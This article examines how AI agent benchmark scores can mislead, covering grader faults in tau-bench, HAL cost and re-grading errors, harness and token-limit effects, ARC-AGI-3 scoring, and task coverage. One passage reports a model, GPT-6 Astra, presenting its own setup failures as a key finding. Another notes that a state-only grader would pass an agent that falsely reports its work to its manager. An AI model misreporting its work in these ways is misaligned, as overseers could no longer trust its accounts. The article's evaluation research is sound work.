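Most of the Generalist's gain came from tasks whose answer key contains only lookups. The grader passes any run on these tasks that leaves the records unchanged, which is how the do-nothing agent passed. Tool-Calling had already received the same credit, so the new comparison is more equal, but these passes are weak evidence that either agent helped the customer. On tasks that require a change to the records, the Generalist's pass rate rose only from 28% to 33%. These new passes are stronger evidence because the agent had made the required change in all 23 runs.

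The Generalist still trails with seven models, but by 3 points or less with five of them. With 40 to 82 Generalist runs per model, gaps that small could be due to chance. The harnesses also have different step limits, and Tool-Calling puts the airline's policy in the prompt, while the Generalist has to open a file to read it.

### Doubled costs and re-graded runs

HAL publishes the cost of each entry so that readers can weigh accuracy against price. Many calls to a model pass through two layers of software that each log the call, and HAL counted both records. This exactly doubled the reported cost of 70 of the 134 runs with logs, while 46 had the correct cost. For example, HAL listed a run of Claude Opus 4.1 at high reasoning effort at $149.98 when it cost $74.99. Because HAL doubled only some costs, an agent could look more expensive than a rival that actually cost more.

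The third error affects people who study the records. τ-bench's grader carries out the actions in the answer key to work out the correct final state, and the environment adds them to the same list as the agent's actions. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of HAL's 2,334 public airline records. In 58 of those records, the agent made no tool calls, yet the record shows a complete, correct solution. Anyone who trains a model on these records trains it partly on the answer key.

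The fourth error came from re-grading. τ²-bench has a command that applies a new grader to saved runs, which is supposed to keep old and new scores comparable. Liu tried it on three sets of tasks:

- **Banking.** The maintainers had announced a correction and warned that scores would change. It turned failures into passes and no passes into failures, but it still reversed 4 of the 136 pairs among 17 entries and moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth.
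- **Airline.** A new release changed the grading criteria for 14 of the 50 tasks without a warning about comparability. The result changed in 77 of 800 saved runs, some in each direction, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places.
- **Telecom.** The command misread the type of four files and rebuilt the environment without the simulated customer's tools. Scores fell by 59 to 82 points, in one case from 99% to 17%, and the command reported them as normal results.

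The banking change isn't an error in the same sense as the telecom one. If the correction was right, the old ranking was wrong. But comparing a re-graded score with one from the old grader can be unfair.

Liu proposes that leaderboards show the share of runs that reached the grader next to each score, since "30% accuracy, 51% graded" would have made readers suspicious. Costs would count each model call once, and the leaderboard would also show the ratio of the total for all log entries to that figure. A ratio of exactly two is an obvious sign of double counting. Each recorded action would have a label showing whether the agent, the simulated user or the grader took it. Each score would include its grader version, and each re-grading would list the changed results and stop if the replay differed too much from the original run. The downloadable data would include any corrections, because people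 who already have a copy may never see a notice on a website.

These checks take little effort and would have caught the errors Liu found. They would miss others, such as a grader that runs every time but compares the records with the wrong answer. HAL's team confirmed its three errors and posted notices within five weeks of Liu's report, but the old numbers were still on the leaderboard in early November. Liu expects similar faults elsewhere because most agent benchmarks use software of this kind, but has examined only two leaderboards. None of the errors changes which generation of models appears stronger, but they matter for closer comparisons, which are usually what people need a leaderboard for.

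### Harness differences and leaked examples

Developers often tune the harness to their own model. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL, 2025) lists the set-ups behind scores published elsewhere. In the set-ups for two Claude models on τ-bench's airline tasks, the policy included extra text telling the model to make better use of its reasoning or of a planning tool. HAL's common set-up didn't include this text, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

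Some differences in set-up don't matter. Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, part of a public collection of ready-made tests, ran GPT-5 on τ²-bench with one attempt per task and no limit on messages. The official leaderboard allows 100 messages and averages four attempts. GPT-5 scored 82.5% on retail tasks in the Inspect Evals run and 81.6% on the leaderboard, 93.9% and 95.8% on telecom, and 58.0% and 62.5% on airline, where the standard error was 7.1 points. All three differences are small enough to be random variation.

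Evaluators would ideally run every model in every harness to separate the effect of the model from that of the harness, but this is expensive. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analysed 29,923 HAL runs covering 54 models and 13 harnesses. Many combinations were missing, so the analysis could only partly separate the two effects.

A harness can also contain the answers. HAL once had a third airline agent, Few-Shot, whose prompt included worked examples. According to HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* page, HAL removed the agent's results in December 2025 because the file of examples contained tasks from the test. Unlike contamination, this leak was in the harness rather than the model, so the same model in another harness would not have had the examples.

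HAL's team found the leak by analysing the logs; the scores alone would not have revealed it. In Liu's figures for the tasks in the table above, GPT-4.1 had a pass rate of 51% with Few-Shot and 29% with Tool-Calling. But DeepSeek V3 scored 22% with Few-Shot and 38% with Tool-Calling, and the average over the nine models was only about 2 points higher with the leaked examples. The two prompts differ in other ways and the samples are small, so these figures don't measure the effect of the leak.

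### Where the token limit falls

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Long runs are expensive, so evaluators usually limit the tokens, steps or time an agent can use on a task. An agent that reaches the limit fails, even if it was close to finishing.

Suppose two agents attempt the same 100 tasks. With a limit of one million tokens per task, the first solves 50 and the second 45. With a limit of ten million, the first solves 55 and the second 70. Which agent leads depends on the token limit. At some limit in between they tie, and an evaluator who tested only there might think the benchmark could no longer separate them.

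In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at AISI measured scores over a wide range of token limits. They tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five benchmarks, with limits of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, at least ten times what is typical. When a conversation grew too long, the harness replaced the older part with a summary. Agents could submit up to 999 answers. In one set of runs they learned whether each answer was correct, and in another they didn't. The study also used earlier AISI results from two sets of hacking tests.

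Larger token limits helped on most of the benchmarks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from one million tokens to ten million improved performance on two programming benchmarks by about 25%. About 8% of the tasks in AISI's main set of hacking tests were solved only at ten million tokens or more. With a limit below 30 million, no model completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model's performance levelled off within the usual limit. According to AISI, extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code.

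Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so a low limit makes generations look closer together than they are. It can also make scores appear to have reached the attainable ceiling. If 30% of a benchmark's tasks need more tokens than the limit allows, even the best agents will level off at around 70%. The simplest check is to raise the limit and see whether scores rise. McFadyen and colleagues warn that caps on steps and time can have the same effect.

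The token limit even changes how fast AI seems to be improving. AISI estimates the longest hacking tasks, measured by how long they take a human expert, that a model can complete 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from about 2 hours to 14. For models released over the past year, the trend in task length was about 60% steeper at the higher limit.

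Some of these gains depend on help that a user may not have. Letting an agent submit answers until it is told that one is correct is closer to measuring pass@k than to measuring a single attempt. This feedback is realistic for an attacker, who can see whether a break-in worked, but less so for a programmer whose tests are incomplete. AISI also emphasises widening gaps between models rather than changes in which model leads, so the invented example shows only that a reversal is possible.

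McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing a curve of each model's score against the number of tokens used, and comparing models at the same token limits across a wide range. Models run at the same token limit can still differ in price, because developers charge different amounts per token, so a buyer may prefer a curve of score against dollars spent.

### People and models on ARC-AGI-3

Comparisons between AI and people raise the same problems. ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small puzzle games, is a well-documented example. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, released it in March 2026. Players act on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and must work out both the rules and the goal. Each game has several levels, and 25 are public games.

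*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the benchmark's technical report, describes tests of 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games at a centre in San Francisco. They received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Each person attempted a game only once, without having seen it before. The foundation excluded rushed, low-effort sessions and considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of about ten people had completed it.

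In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation says that people and models received identical information. Both learned which actions were available, and neither was told that this was an ARC test. The conditions still differed in other ways:

| | People | Models in the original official harness |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | Shown on a screen | Sent as text |
| Memory | Their own | A record of recent moves and short notes, without the private reasoning behind them |
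| Limit | 20 minutes per game, with a hard stop at 30 | Five times the human baseline number of actions per level |

The report argues that the text format isn't what limits models' performance. In a version of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% with no special harness and 97.1% with one built by researchers at Duke University. This shows that a model can play at least one of the games from text, but the format may still affect scores.

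The foundation's claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people completed each one. On the public games, its figures add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%. At launch, the best model scored 0.5%, but as The Decoder pointed out, that number is on a different scale. It measures how efficiently the model played:

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

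Here a is the number of actions the model took and h is the human baseline. If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 would score 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* also caps the score based on the levels completed, so a model that finishes four of the five can score at most 10/15, or 66.7%. The final score is the average over all games.

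Models that perform very differently can get similar scores. A model that completes all five levels with twice the baseline number of actions scores 25%, while one that matches the baseline on the first two and fails the third scores 3/15, or 20%. The action limit can also lower a score by more than the technical report suggests. The report calls the limit's effect negligible because a level that takes five times the baseline number of actions scores only 4% anyway. But models must play the levels in order, so a model stopped on the second level also can't attempt the rest.

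Critics objected most to the baseline. At launch, it was set by the second-best of about ten players on each level, so most people would have scored well below the "human" 100%. Squaring the ratio increased the penalty for everyone below the baseline. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, replied in an online discussion that the testers were ordinary people, many of them unemployed or underemployed, whereas other benchmarks use experts with doctorates. He added that the formula was meant to discount brute force and was similar to a standard measure in robot navigation. This is a fair defence of the choice of testers and of measuring efficiency, but it doesn't justify using the second-best player to represent people in general.

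In April 2026, the foundation changed the baseline to the median player, partly because a lucky early choice could decide who came second. It also raised the maximum for a level from 100% to 115%, so one weak level no longer rules out a perfect total. The two changes raised scores by about half a percentage point. The median still includes only people who completed the level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, so 48% is a better mark of average human performance than 100%.

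### Equal conditions or best conditions

OpenAI mainly objected to how the official harness handled memory. The harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the conversation grew too long. OpenAI changed the harness to keep the reasoning and summarise old material, as its own products do. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using a sixth of the output tokens. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair.

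Both positions are reasonable. If every model runs in the same harness, no model can score higher because it was given a better one. The foundation has reason to worry about this, since the Duke harness took Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. But the same harness can suit one model better than another. OpenAI trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning, and the official harness discarded it, whereas the human testers could remember their plans from one move to the next.

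ARC Prize now publishes two scores, one for each of its harnesses. The standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it writes, and the "Provider Adapter" harness uses the memory features that the model's developer designed. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra at maximum reasoning effort scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. With the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

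By December 2026, the harness also affected the ranking. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2%, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra with 70.3%, while Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8%. With adapters, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% and Gemini 97.5%, reducing the gap between them from 20.5 points to 2.5. The adapter scores are close to saturation, while the standard scores still leave room to tell models apart.

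Even the standard scores may not come from equal conditions. ARC Prize's testing policy limits each run to $10,000, but the published GPT-6 Astra runs cost between $17,332 and $49,791. If other models had to stay within the limit, the comparison favours Astra. The policy also specifies a single run per score. On the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning turned off and 17.5% at low effort, which could reflect how the model actually behaves at those settings or just variation between runs.

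Scores under equal conditions are most useful to a researcher who wants to know whether one model handles unfamiliar problems better than another when both get the same help. A company choosing a product needs each system's score under the conditions that suit it best, at a price the company would pay. Anyone trying to find the most a model can do also needs its best score, but with a much larger budget.

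Scores obtained under best conditions are easier to inflate. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues ran the public games with Claude Opus 4.8, then used Claude Fable 5 to rerun every game that scored below 80 and kept the higher score. This is a legitimate way to measure what the combined system can do, but a rival with only one attempt per game would be at a disadvantage. A fair comparison of best set-ups would give every team the same number of attempts and spending limit, and have them tune their harnesses on games outside the test.

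## What a benchmark's tasks leave out

Sound tasks and equal conditions make a score accurate for the tasks in the set, but people usually want to know whether an agent has a broader ability, such as customer service. How well a score reflects that ability depends on coverage, the extent to which a benchmark's tasks and checks represent the ability it claims to measure. The tasks can leave out levels of difficulty or situations that occur in the real work, and the grader can leave parts of a run unchecked.

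Users sometimes suggest the wrong approach, and a benchmark whose users never do this doesn't test how models respond to it. *XYEval* (2026) added misleading suggestions to tasks from several benchmarks, including τ²-bench. On the original τ²-bench tasks, five models scored between 85.6% and 91.4%. With the suggestions, they scored between 53.8% and 79.2%, and Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from first place to third. The models had looked nearly equal only because the original tasks left out misleading suggestions. The same change to SWE-bench Verified also lowered all five scores but didn't spread them further apart.

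A benchmark can also leave out harder tasks. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han et al., 2026) describes a benchmark of professional computer work and compares it with Terminal-Bench, whose tasks take people minutes to hours. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, solves 82% of Terminal-Bench, but it solved 23.3% of 105 Linux tasks from Agents' Last Exam, many of them based on projects that took experts days or weeks. The Agents' Last Exam tasks also come from different fields, so difficulty may not explain the whole drop.

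Some benchmarks grade only part of what an agent does. AutomationBench gives agents office tasks in a small simulated company. According to Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, the grader scores only the data the agent leaves behind, not its reply. An agent that updates the right records and then gives its manager a false account of what it did would still pass. Artificial Analysis (2026) describes similar grading in EnterpriseOps-Gym, which checks the final state of a company's databases but not the steps the agent took. Xuan and colleagues mapped a selection of interactive benchmarks by what each one measures and found that most focused on task success. Few measured whether an agent notices its own mistakes and recovers from them, although the recorded runs contain the evidence.

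*VitaBench* (2025), from the LongCat team at the Chinese delivery company Meituan, grades more of the run. Some of its tasks ask for recommendations or planning, which leave the records unchanged and so can't be graded by comparing databases. *VitaBench* gives each task a list of criteria, such as a restaurant within 500 metres. A language model reads the run in overlapping segments and ticks off each criterion the agent meets, and the agent passes only if it meets them all. However, ticks are never removed, so an agent that booked a suitable restaurant and later cancelled the booking by mistake could keep its tick, while a check of the final records would catch the error.

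### Why a high score on a narrow set is weak evidence

Suppose a benchmark's tasks represent a share c of the situations in a job. If an agent's success rate is s in those situations and u in the rest, its success rate on the whole job is

c × s + (1 − c) × u

With c = 0.6 and s = 0.95, this is 0.57 + 0.4u, which could be anything from 57% to 97%. Testing on ten thousand more tasks of the same kind would make the estimate of s very precise but wouldn't narrow the range for u. The usual error bars leave out this uncertainty because they are calculated as if the benchmark's tasks were drawn from everything that matters.

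Readers normally assume that u is close to s. This is reasonable if both depend on the same general skill, but less so if developers have tuned their agents on tasks like the benchmark's, which can raise s without raising u.

Two benchmarks of paid work show how far apart s and u can be. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews OpenAI's GDPval, which consists mostly of research and writing tasks, and the Remote Labor Index, which consists of old freelance projects. Both measure how often experts consider an AI's work at least as good as a professional's. In February 2026 the best score was 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. The projects in the index took people much longer, 29 hours on average compared with 7, and most are design, video or audio work because graders had to be able to judge the results by looking or listening. The low score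 was also partly due to the harnesses, which lacked standard design software such as Photoshop. By July, with better harnesses and newer models, the best score on the index had risen to 15.8% (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*). Neither benchmark covers remote work in general, and the score on one would have been a poor guide to the score on the other.

### When the customer also has to act

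In τ-bench, only the agent can change anything. Mia Li answered questions, but the agent did all the searching and booking. In technical support, however, the agent can't operate the customer's phone. Sierra, the company where Yao and colleagues built τ-bench, released τ²-bench in 2025 to cover this situation, which it calls dual control.

The new benchmark adds a set of telecom tasks in which the customer has a problem such as a broken data connection or picture messages that won't send. The agent can look up the account and enable or disable features on the company's side. Only the simulated customer, who has a separate set of tools, can check the phone's status, restart it or change its settings. For example, an agent might enable roaming on the account and then have to get the customer to turn on roaming on the phone and report whether the connection works. A program assembles these tasks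 from small steps that code can check.

τ²-bench can also run in a solo mode, where the agent controls the phone as well and there is nobody to guide. Sierra compared the two modes and found that success rates fell by up to 25 points when agents had to work through the customer. The drop affected agents built on GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, which were among the stronger models at the time. Agents that could find and repair a fault on their own often failed to talk someone else through the same kind of repair. τ-bench couldn't have revealed this, however many airline tasks it had.

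The solo mode makes this better evidence than a comparison between two unrelated benchmarks, because it shows what the agents can do without the customer. The simulated customer may still have caused some of the failures. Sierra tried to limit this by tying the customer's answers to the state of the simulated phone, so that it can't invent a setting or contradict what the agent sees. However, Zhou and colleagues found that simulated customers in τ-bench were more forthcoming than people, so agents might lose more than 25 points with real callers.

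The gap in agents' abilities that τ-bench revealed is now much smaller. GPT-5 later scored about 95% on the telecom tasks, which leaves little room to separate the best models. That score is good evidence that GPT-5 can guide a cooperative simulated customer through a known family of phone faults. It is weaker evidence that GPT-5 can help a family arguing over a shared account. Sierra lists conversations with several people among the situations it would like to add.

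In a comparison table, *VitaBench* lists two further gaps in both τ-bench and τ²-bench: ambiguous goals, and requests that span several kinds of service. The best agent it tested solved 48.3% of tasks within one service, such as food delivery or travel booking, and 30.0% of tasks that combined services. These were 2025 models, so the scores are out of date, but the size of the drop suggests that leaving out combined tasks mattered. VitaBench has a tick in every column of the table, but the team that built it also chose the columns, so the table is a poor measure of overall coverage.

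### Two models that tie on an index

Averaging many benchmarks should improve coverage, since each one fills some of the others' gaps. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this by placing results from many benchmarks on one scale. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly tied at the top of the index. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested these two and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work. People graded the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, and no model met the standard on any task.

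*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), an earlier round published in October, explains what these percentages mean. Each task has a list of requirements that Epoch would apply to a person's work, and the score is the share the model meets. At 100%, Epoch would be willing to hand the task over to the model. At 65%, it would reject the work or send it back, and someone would have to find and fix every mistake.

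The models often made mistakes of judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. Benchmark builders also favour such work because it is easy to grade, so an average that includes more benchmarks may still not measure judgement.

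Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October round had only 11 tasks. If the November comparison was the same size, its 17-point average gap could be due to chance unless the gap was fairly consistent across tasks. The standard error of the average is the standard deviation of the gaps on individual tasks divided by √11, and with so few tasks the average must exceed about 2.2 standard errors to be statistically significant. A 17-point gap is therefore significant only if the standard deviation is below about 25 points. A lead of 10 to 25 points on every task would easily pass this test, but a huge lead on three tasks and a tie on the rest might not. The models' predecessors, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, tied at 65% in October. Fable may have improved much more than its rival in one release, but small changes in the tasks or grading could also have contributed to the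 gap.

The finding that no model met the standard also has limits. An agent that could do 24% of Epoch's tasks would still fail all 11 in a random sample about 5% of the time. The sample wasn't random, because Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 learned to do it acceptably on most first tries. Removing it leaves more room to measure progress, but the remaining tasks understate how much of Epoch's work AI can already do.

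Even so, 11 tasks are enough to refute the claim that a model near the top of the index could replace an Epoch researcher without supervision, because a model that could do so wouldn't fail every task. The study's results wouldn't transfer to a law firm, but its method is a useful template for a company choosing between two models. Testing both on ten or so of the company's own tasks, graded by the people who would use the output, may be more informative than a one-point difference on an index.

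### Planning coverage from a list of occupations

Epoch chose tasks from one workplace. Sun and colleagues tried to cover professional computer work as a whole, and they started from a list that someone else had made. The US government classifies jobs into 867 detailed occupations, and its O*NET database describes the tasks, activities and software in each. They built Agents' Last Exam from these records in three steps:

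1. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, read all 1,016 O*NET entries, which include variants of some occupations. It kept those whose main products a person can make on a computer, with expert knowledge, in a form that someone can check. After merging the variants, this left 117 occupations.
2. The team grouped occupations with similar work into 51 fields, such as manufacturing operations or biomolecular design. An occupation could belong to more than one.
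3. They added four fields for newer kinds of work that the government's list doesn't include, which made 55.

Experts in each field then submitted projects they had already completed. Reviewers screened the proposals, engineers turned them into working tasks with automatic graders, and a committee of experts checked the result. The pool has 1,490 tasks, and about a tenth are public.

Starting from an outside list makes it harder to collect only the tasks that are easy to find, and the list also shows what other benchmarks miss. When Sun and colleagues sorted earlier benchmarks into their 55 fields, SWE-bench covered 5, Terminal-Bench 6 and GDPval 16. Sixteen major benchmarks together left 13 fields uncovered. Agents' Last Exam covers all 55, which is expected because its builders defined the fields.

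The list still depends on some choices, since another model or prompt might have kept different occupations in the first step. Requiring checkable results also excludes some of the work in each field. The paper gives the example of designing a role-playing game with monsters, which has no definite right answer. An agent may instead have to reproduce an existing game, so that a program can compare its version with the original. This tests technical skill but leaves out most of a game designer's job.

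The public tasks form three tiers, with a few tasks in more than one. Near-Term has 67 tasks that current agents can partly do, Full-Spectrum has 55 that span all the fields, and Last-Exam has the 38 hardest. The table shows the share of tasks on which selected agents earned full credit in the June 2026 paper and the total cost of the runs.

| Agent | Near-Term | Full-Spectrum | Last-Exam | Overall | Cost |
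|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 38.1% | 22.7% | 0% | 24.0% | $570 |
| ALE-Claw (the paper's own harness) with GPT-5.5 | 32.8% | 23.6% | 2.6% | 23.0% | $326 |
| Claude Code with Fable 5 | 34.3% | 20.9% | 0% | 22.0% | $2,402 |
| Cursor with GPT-5.5 | 32.1% | 20.0% | 2.6% | 20.7% | $180 |
| Cursor with Composer 2.5 | 34.3% | 18.2% | 0% | 20.4% | $87 |

These scores are far from any plausible ceiling, but they are too close together to rank the leading agents reliably. With 152 distinct tasks, the standard error of a score near 24% is about 3.5 points, and all the scores in the table fall within 3.6 points of each other. In the Last-Exam tier, a score of 2.6% means one task solved out of 38. Scores there are low partly because the tier is defined as tasks that most agents fail. The tier will be useful for detecting a breakthrough, but for now most of its scores are tied at zero.

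### Breadth against cost and quality

The Full-Spectrum tier has 55 tasks, one for each of 55 fields. An agent that fails the only music production task might be bad at music production in general, or it might have had trouble with one file format. Evaluators would need 25 tasks per field to bring the standard error for a single field down to 10 percentage points at a pass rate of 50%. Covering every field would then take 1,375 tasks, and a single run would cost roughly $4,000 to $14,000 at the $3 to $10 per task that Sun and colleagues report for leading agents. Repeating the runs to measure reliability would multiply that cost.

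The full pool of 1,490 tasks contains less variety than its size suggests, because many tasks repeat the same procedure with different input files. For example, one manufacturing procedure is repeated for 18 different workpieces. An agent that fails on the first will probably fail on most of the others, so these tasks provide less information than 18 tasks with different procedures would.

Breadth also makes quality harder to control. OpenAI needed experienced engineers to find the narrow tests in SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks were all in one programming language. An equally careful audit of Agents' Last Exam would need people who can tell whether an orchestral score is correct and others who can judge a simulation of plastic flowing into a mould. The review process includes screening for graders that are too strict or too lenient, but 323 of the 1,490 tasks had not yet had their final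 check when the paper came out.

A narrower benchmark can include more tasks in each field. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argue that choosing fields by their share of the economy or from O*NET is a mistake because AI's effects are so uneven. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, or about 19 per field. It covers fields where they expect the best models to matter most, including chip design, biology and law, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. This is a sensible choice for someone comparing expensive new models, but it relies on the researchers' forecast of where AI will be useful. A labour economist who wants to know which jobs AI might change next needs the fields that GDPx omits.

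Neither list of fields shows which situations the tasks leave out. In Agents' Last Exam, the agent receives a description and some files, then works alone until it submits a result. Brand and Burnham criticize GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents for the same lack of interaction. Each gives one fixed prompt, without the questions, changes of mind and feedback that surround most professional work. Brand and Burnham expect high scores to mean that professionals delegate more tasks, not that AI can take over whole jobs. A benchmark can therefore cover 55 fields and still leave out users who take actions themselves, which τ²-bench added for one field.

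### How new tasks change the total

Adding tasks to fill a gap in coverage can change how agents rank, because a total score is an average weighted by the number of tasks of each kind. Suppose one agent solves 80% of coding tasks and 40% of legal tasks, while another solves 60% and 70%. On a benchmark with 80 coding tasks and 20 legal ones, the first agent leads by 72% to 62%. If the maintainers add 60 good legal tasks and keep the old tasks the same, the second agent leads by 65% to 60%, even though neither agent has changed.

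A model's overall score on Agents' Last Exam depends on which fields the tasks cover. With partial credit included, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 both averaged roughly 55 to 85% in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environment, but less than 25% in education. Adding education tasks would lower both models' overall scores, and a reader might mistake the drop for a decline in ability. The task set has already changed once. Snorkel AI, which helped fund the benchmark, lists 122 reference tasks in version 1.1, so a score on that version isn't directly comparable with the 24.0% in the paper.

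The mix of tasks can also decide which model leads. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Fable 5.1 scored 164. On the software benchmarks alone, Fable led 167 to 164, so an index with more software benchmarks could have put Fable first overall. Kan and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx in the same month that it trailed Fable 5.2 by 17 points on Epoch's tasks. Both results can be right, because chip design and trading are different work from planning a research project.

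Publishing a score for each field alongside the total lets readers weight the fields to match their own work. Maintainers who want a stable total can fix each field's weight in advance, so that a new legal task makes the legal score more precise without increasing its share of the total. Fixed weights don't keep totals comparable when the new tasks are harder than the old ones or add an entirely new field. The maintainers then have to run some of the same agents on both versions. This costs several hundred or several thousand dollars per agent, and the broadest benchmarks are the most expensive to keep comparable.

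## Correcting a benchmark: the case of τ-bench

Repairing faulty tasks can change a benchmark's scores as much as adding new ones. τ-bench is a useful case because researchers have published the corrections and the scores before and after them. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed all 165 airline and retail tasks by hand, corrected the answer keys, filled in vague customer instructions, and released the result as τ-bench Verified.

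### What the audit found

Cuadron and colleagues, who work at Amazon, estimate that faults in the original tasks limited scores to about 70% on airline and about 92% on retail. Their appendix lists corrected answer keys for 24 of the 50 airline tasks and 18 of the 115 retail tasks. They also found 31 of the airline instructions and 53 of the retail ones lacked enough detail.

Some answer keys required the agent to break the company's policy. In one airline task, a customer complains about a delay but doesn't want to change or cancel the flight. The policy allows compensation only after a change or cancellation, yet the key included a $150 certificate, so an agent that followed the policy failed. Three retail keys required exchanging an item for an identical one, although the policy says the customer must choose a different option.

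The number of corrected keys overstates the damage to scores, because a correct agent could still have passed some of the faulty tasks. If all 24 faulty airline tasks had rejected every correct solution, the ceiling would have been 26 tasks out of 50, or 52%. A ceiling of 70% is 35 tasks, so a correct agent could still have passed about 9 of the 24. On retail, a ceiling of 92% is about 106 tasks, so a correct agent could still have passed about half of the 18 tasks with faulty keys. Several corrections only remove an unnecessary search or calculation from the key, or replace one lookup tool with another. These steps did not affect the grade because τ-bench's grader compares the final records.

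### The credit card and the checked bags

Mia Li has two credit cards, and her instruction names the one ending in 7447, so the simulated customer can answer if the agent asks which to use. In some other tasks, the instruction says only to pay with "the credit card", although the customer has two on file and the answer key accepts only one. A careful agent asks which to use, but the simulated customer has to make up an answer. If it picks each card half the time, even a perfect agent has a 50% chance of passing, and its pass^8 on that task is 0.4%. Specifying the card in the instruction fixes this.

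The second correction concerns a task with several acceptable results. Three passengers need a business-class round trip from New York to San Francisco, which means cancelling an existing booking and making a new one. The original answer key accepted only a new booking with no checked bags. Cuadron and colleagues replaced the key's single sequence of actions with a list of valid ones, so a booking with zero, three, six or nine free bags now passes.

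They used the same method to accept actions in different sequences. In one airline task, the agent has to upgrade the cabin, change the passenger's name and add three bags, and the corrected key lists three valid sequences. This probably matters less than the choice of bags, because independent changes usually produce the same records in any sequence. Listing alternatives matters more when they lead to different records. In two retail tasks, for example, the customer could give either of two reasons for cancelling an order, and the old key accepted only one.

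Some of the corrections are debatable. In one task, a customer wants to cancel a booking and says that someone has already approved the cancellation by phone. The original key had the agent leave the booking alone, but the corrected key has the agent cancel it. An airline might prefer an agent that doesn't take the customer's word for it. Another corrected key has the agent upgrade a basic economy ticket and then change the flight. When Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same in τ²-bench, the grader marked it as a failure.

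In a third case, a customer has two flights on the same day. The old answer key required the agent to cancel a particular one, while the new key requires it to cancel neither, because it should first ask which one the customer wants to cancel. But the grader checks the records after the conversation ends, so an agent that asks, gets an answer and cancels the right flight would now fail, unless the revised instruction stops the customer from choosing.

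### Scores before and after

Cuadron and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Thinking-235B on both versions. Each score is the average of three runs with at most 30 turns per conversation.

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
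| Qwen3 | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

On the airline tasks, GPT-5 moved from last place to first, and the gap between the best and worst models grew from 6.0 points to 20.4. Cuadron and colleagues conclude that real differences between strong models reappear once the faults are removed.

With 50 tasks, however, the standard error of a score near 50% is about 7 points for a single run. Three runs reduce it to about 5 points if the model's chances of success on different tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, as in Miller's example. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is then 7 to 10 points. The original gap was only 6 points, so chance could easily have produced the original order.

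The gap between GPT-5 and Qwen3 on the corrected tasks is better evidence. Even if the three runs are treated as one, the standard error of the difference is

√( (0.789 × 0.211 + 0.585 × 0.415) / 50 ) ≈ 0.090, or 9 points

GPT-5's 20.4-point lead over Qwen3 is 2.3 times the standard error, above the usual significance threshold of 1.96. Its 6.8-point lead over Claude is below that threshold, so the corrected airline tasks separate GPT-5 from Qwen3 but don't establish a full ranking of the three models.

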